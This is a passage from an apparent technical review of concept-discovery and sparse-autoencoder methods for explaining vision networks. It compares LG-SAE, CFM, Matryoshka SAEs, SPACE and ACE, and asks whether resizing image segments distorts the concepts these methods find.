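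The circuits clearly contain neurons that the network needs for those photographs. But root neurons are unusually active by definition, so removing them might do more damage than removing random neurons even if the links were meaningless. Removing equally active neurons outside the circuits would test whether activity alone explains the damage. A smaller test, in the last block of a ResNet-50, examined the links directly. Removing the strongest links first consistently worsened performance, and restoring them improved it.

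### What a link between layers means

*ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) links predefined concepts in filters from neighbouring layers, using the rank correlation of their scores across images. A link shows only that the two concepts' scores tend to rise and fall together. "Cornered shape" and "digit 7" may be linked because one helps to produce the other, or simply because sevens have corners.

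VCC and Granular Concept Circuits provide stronger evidence because they measure sensitivity, or how a later layer responds to a change in an earlier one. That sensitivity may hold only under the conditions of the measurement, such as small changes for VCC and one photograph for a circuit. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) makes a similar point about SAEs, where researchers usually compute the links between features for a particular input or batch.

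A newer approach learns links that apply to all inputs. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) rebuild the output of one component in each transformer layer as a sum of contributions from sparse features in that layer and all earlier ones. Patch tokens depended mainly on features from the same layer, while the class token combined features from many layers. Keeping only the four most important of the twelve layers' contributions to the final layer recovered the original accuracy. The contributions add up exactly to the reconstructed outputs, but these captured only about 85–95% of the variation in the original outputs.

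None of these links shows that one concept is a spatial part of another. In VCC's graph for "jay", earlier concepts for bird parts, tree branches and background all link to the late bird concepts. A branch can make the network more likely to represent a bird without being part of one. The link's weight doesn't use the positions of the two concepts.

VCC does have some of the necessary information, because its segments are nested. It could count how often segments from a "wheel" cluster lie inside segments from a "truck" cluster, but it doesn't use the nesting to calculate the links. *CFM* (2026) uses location, and links a coarse concept to a finer one when the two tend to occur in the same patches. But the finer concept may not be a part of the coarser one, since "dog" and "animal" would share patches too.

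## Sparse dictionaries for patches and whole images

A vision transformer has separate vectors for the patches (the patch tokens) and for the whole image (the class token), so finding concepts of different sizes may not require cutting up photographs or comparing layers. Researchers can learn one set of concepts from the patch tokens and another from the class token, then test how well the patch concepts predict the image concepts. For example, the patch concepts might include a tyre and a zebra crossing, and the image concepts might include a street scene.

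Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually learn dictionaries of thousands of concepts that cover all classes at once. Unlike ECLAD's clusters, these concepts can overlap in the same patch. SAEs also need less computation than CRAFT to describe a new image, since most use only one matrix multiplication and a rule for which coefficients to keep.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector *x* into coefficients *z*, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from them. In the formula *A* ≈ *ZD*, *x* is one row of *A* and *z* is the matching row of *Z*:

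$$z=\sigma\big((x-b)W+c\big),\qquad \hat{x}=zD+b$$

Training adjusts the encoder's weights *W*, the dictionary *D* and the offsets *b* and *c*. The function *σ* sets most of the coefficients to zero. The loss has three terms:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda R(z)+\alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises coefficients that aren't sparse. The third deals with dictionary entries that no longer activate for any input, usually by training them to reconstruct what the other entries left out.

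In one common design, *σ* sets negative coefficients to zero and *R* is the sum of the rest. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that this penalty makes the coefficients too small. Suppose *x* lies 2 units along a concept vector of length 1. The right coefficient is 2, but minimising (2 − *z*)² + *λz* gives 2 − *λ*/2, or 1.5 if *λ* is 1.

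TopK SAEs avoid this shrinkage by keeping only the *K* largest coefficients. However, every input then gets the same number of concepts, whether it shows plain sky or a crowded street. BatchTopK lets the number vary by keeping the *B* × *K* largest coefficients in a batch of *B* inputs. For example, suppose a sky patch has coefficients of 5, 1 and 0.5, a street patch has 6, 4 and 3, and *K* is 2. TopK keeps two from each patch, while BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, one from the sky and three from the street. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch, so the concepts found in an image don't depend on the other images in the batch.

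An SAE trained on patch tokens treats the 196 patches of a photograph as unrelated examples, because its loss does not depend on patch position. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) criticises this assumption, because objects and textures usually extend over many neighbouring patches. A concept for a dog may then be inactive in some patches that show the dog, so counting active patches could underestimate the concept's extent. The paper proposes an SAE that takes neighbouring patches into account. In synthetic data, this SAE recovered known concepts more reliably than standard SAEs did.

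### Concepts from general to specific

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes how dictionaries can lose all or part of a general concept as they grow. In feature splitting, narrower concepts replace the general one. In feature absorption, the general concept remains but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. In the paper's example, from a language model, a concept for female names stopped responding to "Lily" once the dictionary had a separate entry for that name.

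The pressure to use few concepts causes these gaps. Suppose an ordinary dog has the activation (1, 0) and a poodle has (1, 1). If the SAE's dictionary entries are (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for what distinguishes poodles, a poodle needs two active concepts. If the second entry is (1, 1) instead, a poodle needs only that one, and the "dog" concept is inactive for it.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, counteract this by training several nested dictionaries at once. Each must rebuild the input on its own, using only the first *m* entries of the full dictionary:

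$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\big\lVert x-(z_{1:m}D_{1:m}+b)\big\rVert_2^2+\alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only "dog", and *b* is zero. For a poodle, this dictionary's squared error is 2 if "dog" is inactive and 1 if it is active. Training therefore favours keeping "dog" active, and later entries can add the details. Bussmann and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with known parent and child concepts. An ordinary SAE's parent concepts became inactive when their children were active, while a Matryoshka SAE's stayed active. The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed a real language model's activations slightly less well than the ordinary one.

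Zaigrajew and colleagues apply the same idea to the number of active concepts instead of the size of the dictionary. Their SAE rebuilds each input from its single strongest concept, then from the strongest 2, 4, 8 and so on, and training minimises a weighted sum of the errors. They tested it on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, using one vector per image. The version designed for greater sparsity left only 0.7% of the variation unexplained. But about a sixth of its dictionary was active for an average image, which is at least 700 concepts, far too many for a person to read. Users can limit the number of active concepts after training, but this makes the reconstruction worse.

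### Choosing concepts one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, change the encoder instead of the loss. Their MP-SAE uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks concepts one after another. It starts with the residual *r*<sub>0</sub> = *x* − *b*. At step *t*, it finds the concept vector *d<sub>j</sub>* that best matches the residual and subtracts that concept's contribution:

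$$j_t=\arg\max_j\, d_j\cdot r_{t-1},\qquad r_t=r_{t-1}-(d_{j_t}\cdot r_{t-1})\,d_{j_t}$$

Suppose the dictionary contains "dog" (1, 0, 0), "wolf" (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "collar" (0, 0, 1), and a picture of a dog with a collar has the activation (3, 0, 1). The concepts match it with scores of 3, 2.4 and 1. An encoder that kept the two highest scores would choose "dog" and "wolf". Matching pursuit chooses "dog" first and subtracts its contribution, (3, 0, 0), which leaves (0, 0, 1). "Wolf" now scores 0 and "collar" scores 1, so it chooses "collar" next.

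After each step of matching pursuit, the residual is at right angles to the concept just chosen. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that other SAEs have no mechanism to ensure this. The reconstruction error also never rises as matching pursuit adds concepts, so users can choose the number of concepts after training.

Costa and colleagues tested several SAEs on a synthetic tree with 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each. Ordinary SAEs absorbed child concepts into their parents. A Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart but distorted the relations between siblings. MP-SAE recovered both kinds of relation unless the siblings were very similar. On four vision networks, it explained more of the variation than the other SAEs did with the same number of active concepts. However, MP-SAE assumes that parents and children point in perpendicular directions, which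 may not suit every network. It also chooses the best concept at each step, which doesn't guarantee the best combination.

Results on real images are less encouraging for both approaches. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) linked two concepts as parent and child when the parent was usually active whenever the child was. They then checked, for example, whether the parent was activated by more varied images than the child. On CLIP's image vectors, most SAEs produced hierarchies with only two levels. The version by Zaigrajew and colleagues produced more levels, but only the top two differed clearly in generality. MP-SAE produced no links, because its training makes similar concepts less likely to be active together.

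Absorption also persisted in a milder form. When parent and child were both active, stronger child activations tended to accompany weaker parent activations. Forcing a hierarchy on the SAE didn't solve the problem. In *Digging Deeper* (2026), each top-level concept has its own small dictionary of sub-concepts, which can contribute only when the parent is active. Grandien and colleagues tested a similar design and found that many children were more general than their parents or had no clear meaning.

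The hierarchies that did emerge reflect what the network learned. In one, "birds" led to chickens, which led to roosters, hens and eggs. In another, "pool" led to swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, presumably because CLIP learned from captions that use the same word for all of them.

None of these variants orders concepts by spatial extent, which is separate from generality. The Matryoshka loss and matching pursuit depend only on how well the concepts reconstruct each vector, and an SAE trained on whole-image vectors has no positions from which to measure extent.

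When a Matryoshka SAE learns from patches, a concept's place in the dictionary may be indirectly connected to the area it covers. If sky covers 100 patches of a photograph and a beak covers one, sky contributes 100 times as many training examples. The smallest dictionary has room for few concepts, so it may favour those that cover a large area. But it would also favour a small pattern that occurs in nearly every photograph, so a concept's place in the dictionary is at best a rough guide to its extent.

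### CFM: a nested dictionary for patches

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) built *CFM* (concept foundation model) by training a Matryoshka SAE on CLIP's patch tokens. The dictionary has 8,192 concepts in six groups, from about 65 in the first to about 4,450 in the last. Training used roughly 2 billion patches from 12 million captioned images, and BatchTopK kept an average of 12 concepts per patch. Each concept's coefficients form a 14-by-14 map of the image, so CFM can show where the concept occurs without a separate heatmap method.

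CLIP's patch tokens are noisy, so CFM smooths them before training. A small added layer predicts which patches DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, would represent similarly. Each patch's vector then becomes a weighted average over similar patches. Smoothing makes the concepts much better at locating things in an image. When Wittenmayer and colleagues used them to label every region with a word, the average score across eight benchmarks was 41.4 with smoothing and 28.3 without it.

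The smoothing makes CFM less faithful as an explanation of CLIP alone, because how far a concept spreads across an image then depends partly on a second network, DINO. If DINO's features are similar across a dog's patches, the dog concept may cover the whole animal even where CLIP's own tokens differ.

To link concepts, CFM measures how much of concept *j*'s activation falls in patches where concept *i* is also active. If *a<sub>jp</sub>* is the strength of concept *j* in patch *p*, the measure is

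$$C_{ij}=\frac{\sum_{p:\ i\text{ and }j\text{ active}}a_{jp}}{\sum_{p:\ j\text{ active}}a_{jp}}$$

CFM treats *i* as a parent of *j* if *C<sub>ij</sub>* is at least 0.75. Suppose "rim" is active in three patches with strengths 4, 3 and 1, and "alloy wheels" is active in the first two. The measure is 7/8, so "alloy wheels" is a parent of "rim". If "alloy wheels" is active in ten patches in total, with equal strength, the measure in the other direction is 0.2, so "rim" is not a parent of "alloy wheels".

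The parent in this example has the larger extent, but this isn't always the case. In CFM, the parents of "military vehicle" include "motor car" and "military service", and "electricity" is a parent of "solar panel". The links between parents and children include kinds, parts, materials and looser associations.

The direction of a link can also be unclear. Wittenmayer and colleagues used an AI model to rate 1,000 linked pairs. It rated both concepts as coherent in 727 pairs, but identified a clear direction in only 376 of those. Its direction matched CFM's in 300 of the 376 (80%). Many links may therefore connect concepts that only occur together.

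The nesting also means that a specific concept may make sense only together with its parents, because entries in later groups often describe only what the earlier ones left out. When CFM searched for the word closest to the vector of one such entry, it found "Inspiron", a brand of computer. After adding the vector of the entry's parent, "potatoes", it found "baked potato".

CFM classifies an image using each patch concept's highest and average values over all patches, with no separate concepts for whole images. A linear classifier using these values reached 78.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for one using CLIP's image vector. Replacing the Matryoshka SAE with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE hardly changed the accuracy, so the nesting helps organise the concepts but apparently doesn't improve classification.

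### Two levels of named concepts

An earlier paper, *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023), uses separate concepts for patches and whole images, but takes them from lists of words instead of discovering them. A concept bottleneck model classifies an image using only its scores for a set of concepts. Here, the high-level concepts are class names, such as "Arctic fox", and the low-level concepts are attributes. CLIP compares the class names with the whole image and the attributes with each of 16 patches, which it treats as separate images.

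The model learns which concepts to switch on for each image. It can use an attribute only if the attribute belongs to a high-level concept that is on, so the whole image determines which attributes the model can use in the patches. On ImageNet, this link raised the accuracy of the patch-based classifier from 58.2% to 78.5%. However, the high-level concepts are the class names, so much of the gain may come from whole-image information about the class rather than finer details in the patches.

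Patch size made little difference to classification. Panousis and colleagues divided images from a dataset of bird species into anywhere from 4 to 256 patches, and the patch-based classifier's accuracy stayed between 72% and 74%. Agreement with human-labelled attributes varied more and was best with 16 or 64 patches.

A method that starts from words can also select concepts that have nothing to do with what the picture shows. For the Sussex spaniel, the model's selected concepts included "prone to barking" and an average lifespan, neither of which a patch can show. A discovery method avoids such concepts by finding the patterns first and naming them afterwards.

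### Two dictionaries and a bridge

*Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, by Benou and Riklin Raviv, introduces LG-SAE, a method that discovers concepts in patches and whole images and learns the links between them. It trains a local SAE on patch tokens and a global SAE on image vectors. In the main experiments with CLIP, the local dictionary had 8,192 entries, with 12 active per patch, and the global dictionary had 2,048, with 64 active per image. Benou and Riklin Raviv made the local dictionary larger because patches show a greater variety of patterns.

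A concept is "global" if it comes from the vector for the whole image, regardless of how much of the image it covers. CLIP's image vector can represent a small bird in a large sky, so "bird" could be a global concept that covers only a few patches, while "sky" could be a local concept that covers most of them. LG-SAE separates information about patches from information about whole images, which isn't quite the same as separating small patterns from large ones.

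A matrix *M*, called the bridge, predicts the global concepts from the local ones. If *z̄<sub>L</sub>* contains one pooled value for each local concept, combining its coefficients from all the patches, the prediction is

$$\tilde{z}_G=\max(0,\ M\bar{z}_L+b_M)$$

The entry *M<sub>ij</sub>* measures how much local concept *j* contributes to global concept *i*. Suppose "street" has weights of 3 for "car" and 2 for "crosswalk", the pooled values of "car" and "crosswalk" are 0.2 and 0.1, and the offset is −0.1. The predicted activation of "street" is 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7.

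No weight can be negative, so local concepts can only add to a global one. This makes the links easier to read as part-whole relations, but the bridge can't represent evidence against a concept, such as a steering wheel counting against "bicycle".

A penalty on the weights keeps most of them at zero. In the CLIP experiments, 99.5% of the roughly 16.8 million weights were zero. That still leaves about 84,000 nonzero weights, or 41 per global concept on average, so a short explanation would have to include only the strongest. The predictions accounted for about 81% of the variation in the global coefficients. The rest may depend on information that the local concepts miss, or on combinations that a sum can't express.

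### Training in three stages

LG-SAE begins by training the two SAEs separately. Training them together with the bridge from the start could be unstable, because the bridge would have to connect concepts that kept changing.

It then freezes both dictionaries and trains the bridge with two losses and the penalty. If *x<sub>G</sub>* is the image vector, and *D<sub>G</sub>* and *b<sub>G</sub>* belong to the global SAE's decoder, the total is

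$$\lVert z_G-\tilde{z}_G\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\lVert x_G-(\tilde{z}_GD_G+b_G)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\lVert M\rVert_1$$

The alignment loss, on the left, compares the predicted global coefficients with the real ones. The reconstruction loss, in the middle, measures how well the predictions rebuild the image vector. The two losses penalise different mistakes. If two global concepts, such as "street" and "avenue", have almost the same vector, predicting one instead of the other increases the alignment loss a lot but hardly changes the reconstruction loss.

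In the third stage, LG-SAE alternates between two steps. It first adjusts the local SAE, adding the alignment loss to the usual SAE loss, and then adjusts the bridge to fit the new local concepts. The global dictionary stays fixed.

After the third stage, the local concepts have been trained both to reconstruct patches and to predict the global concepts. The local SAE reconstructed patches as well as one trained on its own, but the extra training could still change what a concept means. Patch tokens carry information from the rest of the image, so a concept for wings could shift towards representing any part of a bird and still reconstruct the patches well.

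### Why pooling matters for small concepts

LG-SAE averages each local concept's coefficients over all patches to get the single number used by the bridge. This favors concepts that cover many patches over small ones. If a small concept has a coefficient of 10 in 4 of 196 patches and zero elsewhere, its average is about 0.2, or 2% of its value where it is active. A sky concept with a coefficient of only 2 in 150 patches would average about 1.5, more than seven times as much. Taking the maximum instead would preserve the small concept's full 10.

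The bridge can compensate by giving small concepts larger weights, but the penalty discourages this. To make the same contribution, a concept active in 4 patches needs 49 times the weight of an equally strong concept active in all 196. This makes the penalty on its link 49 times as large, so training may remove links to small concepts first.

The disadvantage would be even greater for the casting inspector. Shrinking a 900-pixel photograph to CLIP's 224-pixel input makes a 30-pixel pinhole about 7 pixels wide, so it might occupy a single patch. Averaging would then keep about 0.5% of the pinhole's coefficient.

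However, switching to the maximum made the results much worse in Benou and Riklin Raviv's test on links between objects and their parts. The table also includes softmax pooling, a weighted average that gives more weight to patches with larger coefficients. Precision is the share of found links that are correct, recall is the share of correct links that were found, and F1 combines the two.

| Pooling | Precision | Recall | F1 |
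|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.897 | 0.889 | 0.893 |
| Maximum | 0.900 | 0.225 | 0.360 |
| Softmax | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.689 |

The maximum ignores how much of the image a concept covers, and a single stray patch can determine its value. An average may be more informative when the parts are large, as the body of a bird or snake usually is in a photograph. The results aren't broken down by part size, so averaging may still lose the smallest parts. All three kinds of pooling used the same penalty strength, and the maximum might do better with a different one.

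### Recovering parts and wholes

The links test used PartImageNet, a collection of ImageNet photographs with outlines of object parts. It has 11 broad categories, such as birds and snakes, and 40 parts, each belonging to one category. This gives 440 possible pairs of category and part, of which 40 are correct.

For each category, Benou and Riklin Raviv chose the global concept whose activation correlated best with the category's label, and for each part, the local concept whose map correlated best with the part's outlines. They call this anchoring. They counted a link as found if the bridge's weight between the two chosen concepts was above zero.

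They compared the bridge with two statistics computed from the same SAE activations. Co-occurrence is the share of a local concept's total activation that falls in images where the global concept is active. PPMI (positive pointwise mutual information) measures how much more often two concepts appear together than by chance. The table gives the F1 scores for two networks under both rules for choosing active concepts.

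| Method | CLIP, TopK | CLIP, BatchTopK | DINOv2, TopK | DINOv2, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPMI | 0.392 | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.437 |
| Co-occurrence | 0.697 | 0.714 | 0.536 | 0.526 |
| LG-SAE | 0.751 | 0.893 | 0.700 | 0.741 |

In the best case, with CLIP and BatchTopK, LG-SAE found about 36 of the 40 correct links and added about 4 wrong ones. Co-occurrence found 25 and added 5 wrong ones. LG-SAE's advantage was much smaller with TopK. With DINOv2, a newer network in the DINO family, LG-SAE found more correct links than co-occurrence but also added more wrong ones. Its precision with BatchTopK was 0.732, against 0.882 for co-occurrence.

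Most of the gain in the best case came from the third stage of training, when LG-SAE adjusts the local concepts. Before that stage, recall was 0.650 with the reconstruction loss alone, 0.625 with the alignment loss alone and 0.675 with both. It then rose to 0.889. The bridge had therefore found only 27 of the 40 links before the local concepts were adjusted, two more than co-occurrence found. This is stronger evidence for training the local concepts and the bridge to fit each other than for learning a bridge between two finished dictionaries.

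Anchoring limits what the test can show. The test covers at most 51 of the 10,240 concepts, chosen because they match human labels best, and leaves nearly all of the roughly 84,000 links untested. Several local concepts might represent wings, but the test counts only one. The best match for a part could also be poor, since anchoring doesn't require a minimum correlation.

More seriously, the 40 local concepts all stand for object parts, so the test can't detect links to the background. If the bridge connected "bird" to "sky" or "branch", as VCC connected a jay to tree branches, the F1 score wouldn't change. The alignment loss rewards any local concept that helps predict the global one, and sky may well help predict birds. In a separate study, 32 people judged a small sample of other links.

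### From local concepts to predictions

LG-SAE can also serve as a concept bottleneck model, with a linear classifier that uses only the global coefficients. With CLIP, it correctly classified 78.4% of ImageNet images and 54.5% of scene images from Places365. A linear classifier using CLIP's image vector directly reached 80.2% and 55.1%. The global concepts therefore preserve most of the information needed for classification. These results don't test the local concepts or the bridge.

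To explain a prediction, the method multiplies each global coefficient by the classifier's weight for the predicted class. It then ranks the local concepts linked to a global concept by the product of link weight and pooled value, *M<sub>ij</sub>z̄<sub>L,j</sub>*. Because the pooled value is an average, a small part needs a large link weight to rank near the top.

Benou and Riklin Raviv also tested whether removing a part's local concept changes the prediction. They reduced the concept's coefficients inside the outline of the part, averaged over the patches again, and used the bridge to predict how much each global coefficient would change. They then applied those changes to the real global coefficients and classified the image again. Suppose "snake body" has an average of 0.5 and a link weight of 4 to "snake". If 90% of its activation lies inside the outline, setting the coefficients there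 to zero lowers the average by 0.45 and the "snake" coefficient by up to 1.8.

Suppressing the "snake body" concept lowered the probability of the predicted class by up to 16.7 percentage points on average, and by more than 30 points in the most extreme case. Suppressing the same concept outside the outline had much less effect, and suppressing randomly chosen concepts had almost none.

These comparisons are less demanding than they look. Anchoring chose concepts that are active mainly inside the outlines, so there was less activity to suppress outside them. Most randomly chosen concepts are probably inactive in a given image, and suppressing an inactive concept changes nothing. Suppressing other concepts that are active in the same place would be a better control.

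The effect also passes through the bridge rather than through CLIP's own layers. The experiment shows that LG-SAE's classifier responds to the concept as the bridge predicts, but CLIP might respond differently if someone changed its patch tokens directly.

Benou and Riklin Raviv acknowledge that the links are only as reliable as the SAE concepts they connect. If one local concept responds to both feathers and leaves, the bridge may link it to "bird" and "tree", and suppressing it could affect both. They suggest looking for ways to separate mixed concepts and remove weak links.

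## Whether resizing and cropping change what the network detects

ACE enlarges a segment about four to nine times before the network processes it, while SPACE, HU-MCD and ECLAD are designed to avoid this. Enlarging is safe if the network represents an enlarged segment, such as a tyre, much as it represents the same tyre in the original photograph. Otherwise, ACE's clusters describe how the network responds to images it would not normally receive.

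The case for resizing is that ImageNet shows objects at many sizes. A network that recognises both near and distant tyres has probably learned to treat them alike, and would then treat an enlarged segment like any other close-up.

Resizing a segment may change what the network detects in it. *Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) argues that CNNs cope far better with a shifted pattern than with an enlarged one. A late layer may even respond to a simple pattern only because the pattern is large. Adding filters and training on rescaled images can compensate, but a fixed inspection camera does not provide images at varied scales. An enlarged segment also differs from a real close-up because it is blurred, often stretched, and cut off from its surroundings.

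Both sides could therefore be right about different networks, and the evidence has to show where each one is.

### SPACE against ACE

Posada-Moreno and colleagues tested SPACE on photographs in which a feature's size in pixels matters or the feature is small. One open dataset has 40,000 photographs of concrete, half of which show cracks. Another has photographs of metal nuts, including a class of only 22 with coloured marks. The researchers trained VGG-16, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 on each dataset with ten random seeds, and nearly all the networks classified over 99% of the test images correctly. An appendix reports the same procedure for red marks on leather.

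They then looked through the examples of every concept and judged whether it was aligned, meaning that it showed the feature that defines the class. The table gives the average share of aligned concepts. ACE's figures pool its usual three segment sizes. Pooling did better than any single size except for leather in VGG-16, where 15 segments per photograph gave 15%. SPACE's figures are ranges over several patch sizes.

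| Dataset | Method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks | ACE | 45% | 63% | 83% |
| Cracks | SPACE | 94–100% | 86–89% | 87–95% |
| Nuts | ACE | 36% | 23% | 37% |
| Nuts | SPACE | 43–100% | 70–100% | 57–100% |
| Leather | ACE | 9% | 11% | 11% |
| Leather | SPACE | 53–100% | 13–45% | 38–58% |

SPACE did better in every comparison, though only slightly for cracks in VGG-16. The judges can't have been blind to the method, because tiled squares and grey-filled segments look nothing alike. This matters little for cracks, which are hard to mistake for anything else.

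The importance scores differed even more. In two example runs on a VGG-16, SPACE returned a single concept, cracks, with the maximum TCAV score of 1.0. In three ACE runs on the same network, no concept scored above 0.61 and almost half scored zero. Most of ACE's crack concepts also scored close to zero, which would mean that moving towards the crack concept makes the network less likely to detect a crack.

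### The leak in the casting photographs

The casting dataset had 139 photographs of good parts and 141 of defective ones. The classifier made no errors on the test set. SPACE returned seven concepts with 100-pixel patches and eight with 50-pixel patches. In each run, all but one concept scored between 0.71 and 1.0, and pinholes were among the top two.

However, the other important concepts showed yellow lines along an edge and letters on the back of the part, neither of which is a defect. The domain expert told Posada-Moreno and colleagues that the defective parts had come from a different mould, with a slightly different shape and different identifying letters. The network had partly learned to recognise the mould. In a factory, it might have passed a defective part made in the same mould as the good ones, and the perfect test score did not reveal this.

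ACE found the yellow lines, but none of its concepts isolated the pinholes. An inspector who saw only ACE's results would have concluded that the network ignored the defect. This is the most persuasive result for SPACE, because the two methods would have led to different decisions about the same network.

### What else differs between the two methods

Posada-Moreno and colleagues attribute much of SPACE's success to the lack of resizing. But SPACE also differs from ACE in selecting patches with a heatmap, cutting squares instead of superpixels, clustering with OPTICS instead of k-means, and building its random controls differently. Both methods used the same layer, and ACE was also given the PCA step. The appendices vary the architecture, the random seed and the size of the regions, but no experiment changes only the resizing within one method, so the gain can't be credited to scale alone.

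Patch selection could explain much of the difference in alignment. A straight crack across a photograph passes through about 6 of the 36 patches in a six-by-six grid, and SPACE keeps only three or four. If the heatmap is accurate, every patch it clusters contains a crack, so nearly every concept has to be aligned. ACE clusters all its segments, most of which show plain concrete.

The counts for the metal nuts fit this explanation. ACE found an average of 2.4 to 3.8 aligned concepts per run, depending on the network, while SPACE found about one. Some of ACE's concepts may have been near-duplicates, but enlarging the segments clearly didn't stop it from grouping coloured marks together. SPACE had a higher share of aligned concepts mainly because it returned very few others.

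The alignment of ACE's concepts also fell as its segments got smaller. In VGG-16, the share for cracks was 79% with 15 segments per photograph, 78% with 50, 60% with 80 and 23% with 200. Resizing may have contributed, because 200 segments need about 14-fold enlargement, but the share of segments containing a crack would fall steeply even without resizing. If a photograph is a grid of *q* squares, a straight crack passes through only about one in √*q* of them, which is 26% of the squares when *q* is 15 and 7% when *q* is 200.

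Selection may also explain the missing pinholes. Suppose each defective casting has one pinhole. With 200 segments per photograph, only 0.5% of ACE's segments contain a pinhole, so k-means with 25 clusters is unlikely to give pinholes their own cluster. With 50-pixel patches, SPACE keeps 32 of 324 per photograph. If one of the kept patches contains the pinhole, pinholes make up 3% of the patches SPACE clusters. With 100-pixel patches, they make up 12%.

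Patch selection doesn't explain the low importance scores, because it doesn't change the score of a crack concept once a method has found it. Posada-Moreno and colleagues attribute the low scores to the combination of segmentation, padding and interpolation. ACE's controls are whole photographs, so its concept vectors may partly point towards grey padding and enlargement. If moving in that direction lowers the "cracked" score, cracks and plain concrete would both score near zero, which is roughly what happened.

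SPACE's tiled controls should largely avoid this problem, but they also make a high score easier to get. The controls come only from the other classes, and the concrete dataset has one other class, undamaged concrete. The vector therefore separates cracked from undamaged concrete, the same distinction the network was trained to make, so a score of 1.0 is not very surprising when the network's accuracy is 99.9%.

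In the example runs on metal nuts, ACE found the red marks with 15 segments and with 200, but not with 50. If enlargement were the main problem, ACE should have done worst with 200 segments, so this result counts against that explanation.

### Grey filling and enlargement

Grey filling can reduce a network's accuracy even without resizing. Balasubramanian and Feizi removed superpixels from ImageNet photographs in random order and measured a ResNet-50's accuracy as they removed more of each image. Averaged over all amounts removed, accuracy was 35% with black filling, 42% with grey filling, and 54% with layer masking, the technique later used in HU-MCD. The same parts of each image were missing in all three cases, so the differences come from how the missing parts were handled.

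They also tested whether the outline of a hidden object influences the network. They measured the network's accuracy with the object masked, then again after cutting the mask into four pieces and moving each piece to the opposite corner. The network relied more on the outline when the mask was filled with black or grey than it did with layer masking. ACE's segments have outlines of this kind, so two segments might be clustered together partly because their outlines match.

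The effect of grey filling depends on training. A ResNet-50 trained on images with grey patches was far less affected, although it still used the outlines of some objects, such as sunglasses. This supports the general claim, used to defend resizing, that networks can learn to tolerate a distortion they have seen often enough.

Grobrügge and colleagues came closer to testing enlargement by running HU-MCD in three ways. The first used layer masking at the original scale. The second kept the segment in place and made the rest of the photograph grey. The third cropped the segment to its bounding box, made the remaining corners grey and enlarged the crop, as ACE does. They then deleted concepts, the most important first, from 500 validation photographs in ten ImageNet classes and recorded how fast accuracy fell. In a second test, they started from a fully masked picture and put the concepts back.

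Layer masking gave the best results in both tests, and the two grey versions performed about equally. Grobrügge and colleagues present these results only as curves, so any small difference between the grey versions is hard to measure. The similarity surprised them because cropping leaves much less grey around a small segment. For example, a round segment covering 2% of the photograph leaves the image 98% grey at the original scale but only 21% grey after cropping. If grey were the only problem, cropping should have helped. They conclude that changing the segment's size and proportions does enough harm to cancel the benefit of less grey.

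This is plausible, but it infers one unmeasured effect from another. Beyond a certain amount, additional grey may make little difference, in which case cropping had no benefit to cancel. The deletion test could also favour layer masking if the test itself uses layer masking to hide concepts. Comparing a fourth version, enlarged crops with layer masking, to layer masking at the original scale would have shown the effect of cropping and enlarging without grey.

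### Segments that carried no information

The most extreme result comes from Boubekki and colleagues, whose experiment wasn't designed to test resizing. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on three datasets, described each image by its concepts, and trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict the image's class from that description. The table compares CONE-SHAP, which enlarges segments as ACE does, with CRAFT and a version of NAVE that uses only the last block.

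| Dataset | Random guessing | ResNet-50 itself | CONE-SHAP | CRAFT | NAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10% | 99.4% | 10.0% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| STL-10 (everyday objects) | 10% | 87.6% | 10.4% | 88.6% | 88.7% |
| CUB200 (bird species) | 0.5% | 56.8% | 1.1% | 57.2% | 61.6% |

Boubekki and colleagues conjecture that the isolated segments were unlike anything the network had learned, and that CONE-SHAP therefore assigned them to the wrong concepts. An enlarged fragment of a pen stroke is an odd input for a network trained on whole digits.

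However, lost detail alone does not seem to explain such a bad result. A handwritten 1 usually contains much less ink than an 8, so even a crude description should beat guessing. A score of exactly 10% looks more like a failure somewhere in the procedure. The random forest also received the share of the image that each cluster covered for NAVE, but the explanation maps themselves for the other methods. A map of arbitrary cluster numbers may be hard for a random forest to use.

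CRAFT's score also counts against the conjecture. CRAFT normally learns its concepts from enlarged crops, then uses them to describe whole photographs at their original scale. If enlargement had moved the crops to an unrelated part of the network's activations, this transfer should have failed, yet CRAFT matched or slightly beat the classifier's accuracy. Its crops have no grey filling and all grow by the same factor, so moderate, uniform enlargement may be fairly harmless even if ACE's version isn't. However, a random forest can predict the class even from rather poor concepts, so the accuracy doesn't show that CRAFT's concepts are the right ones.

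### Size invariance in the activations

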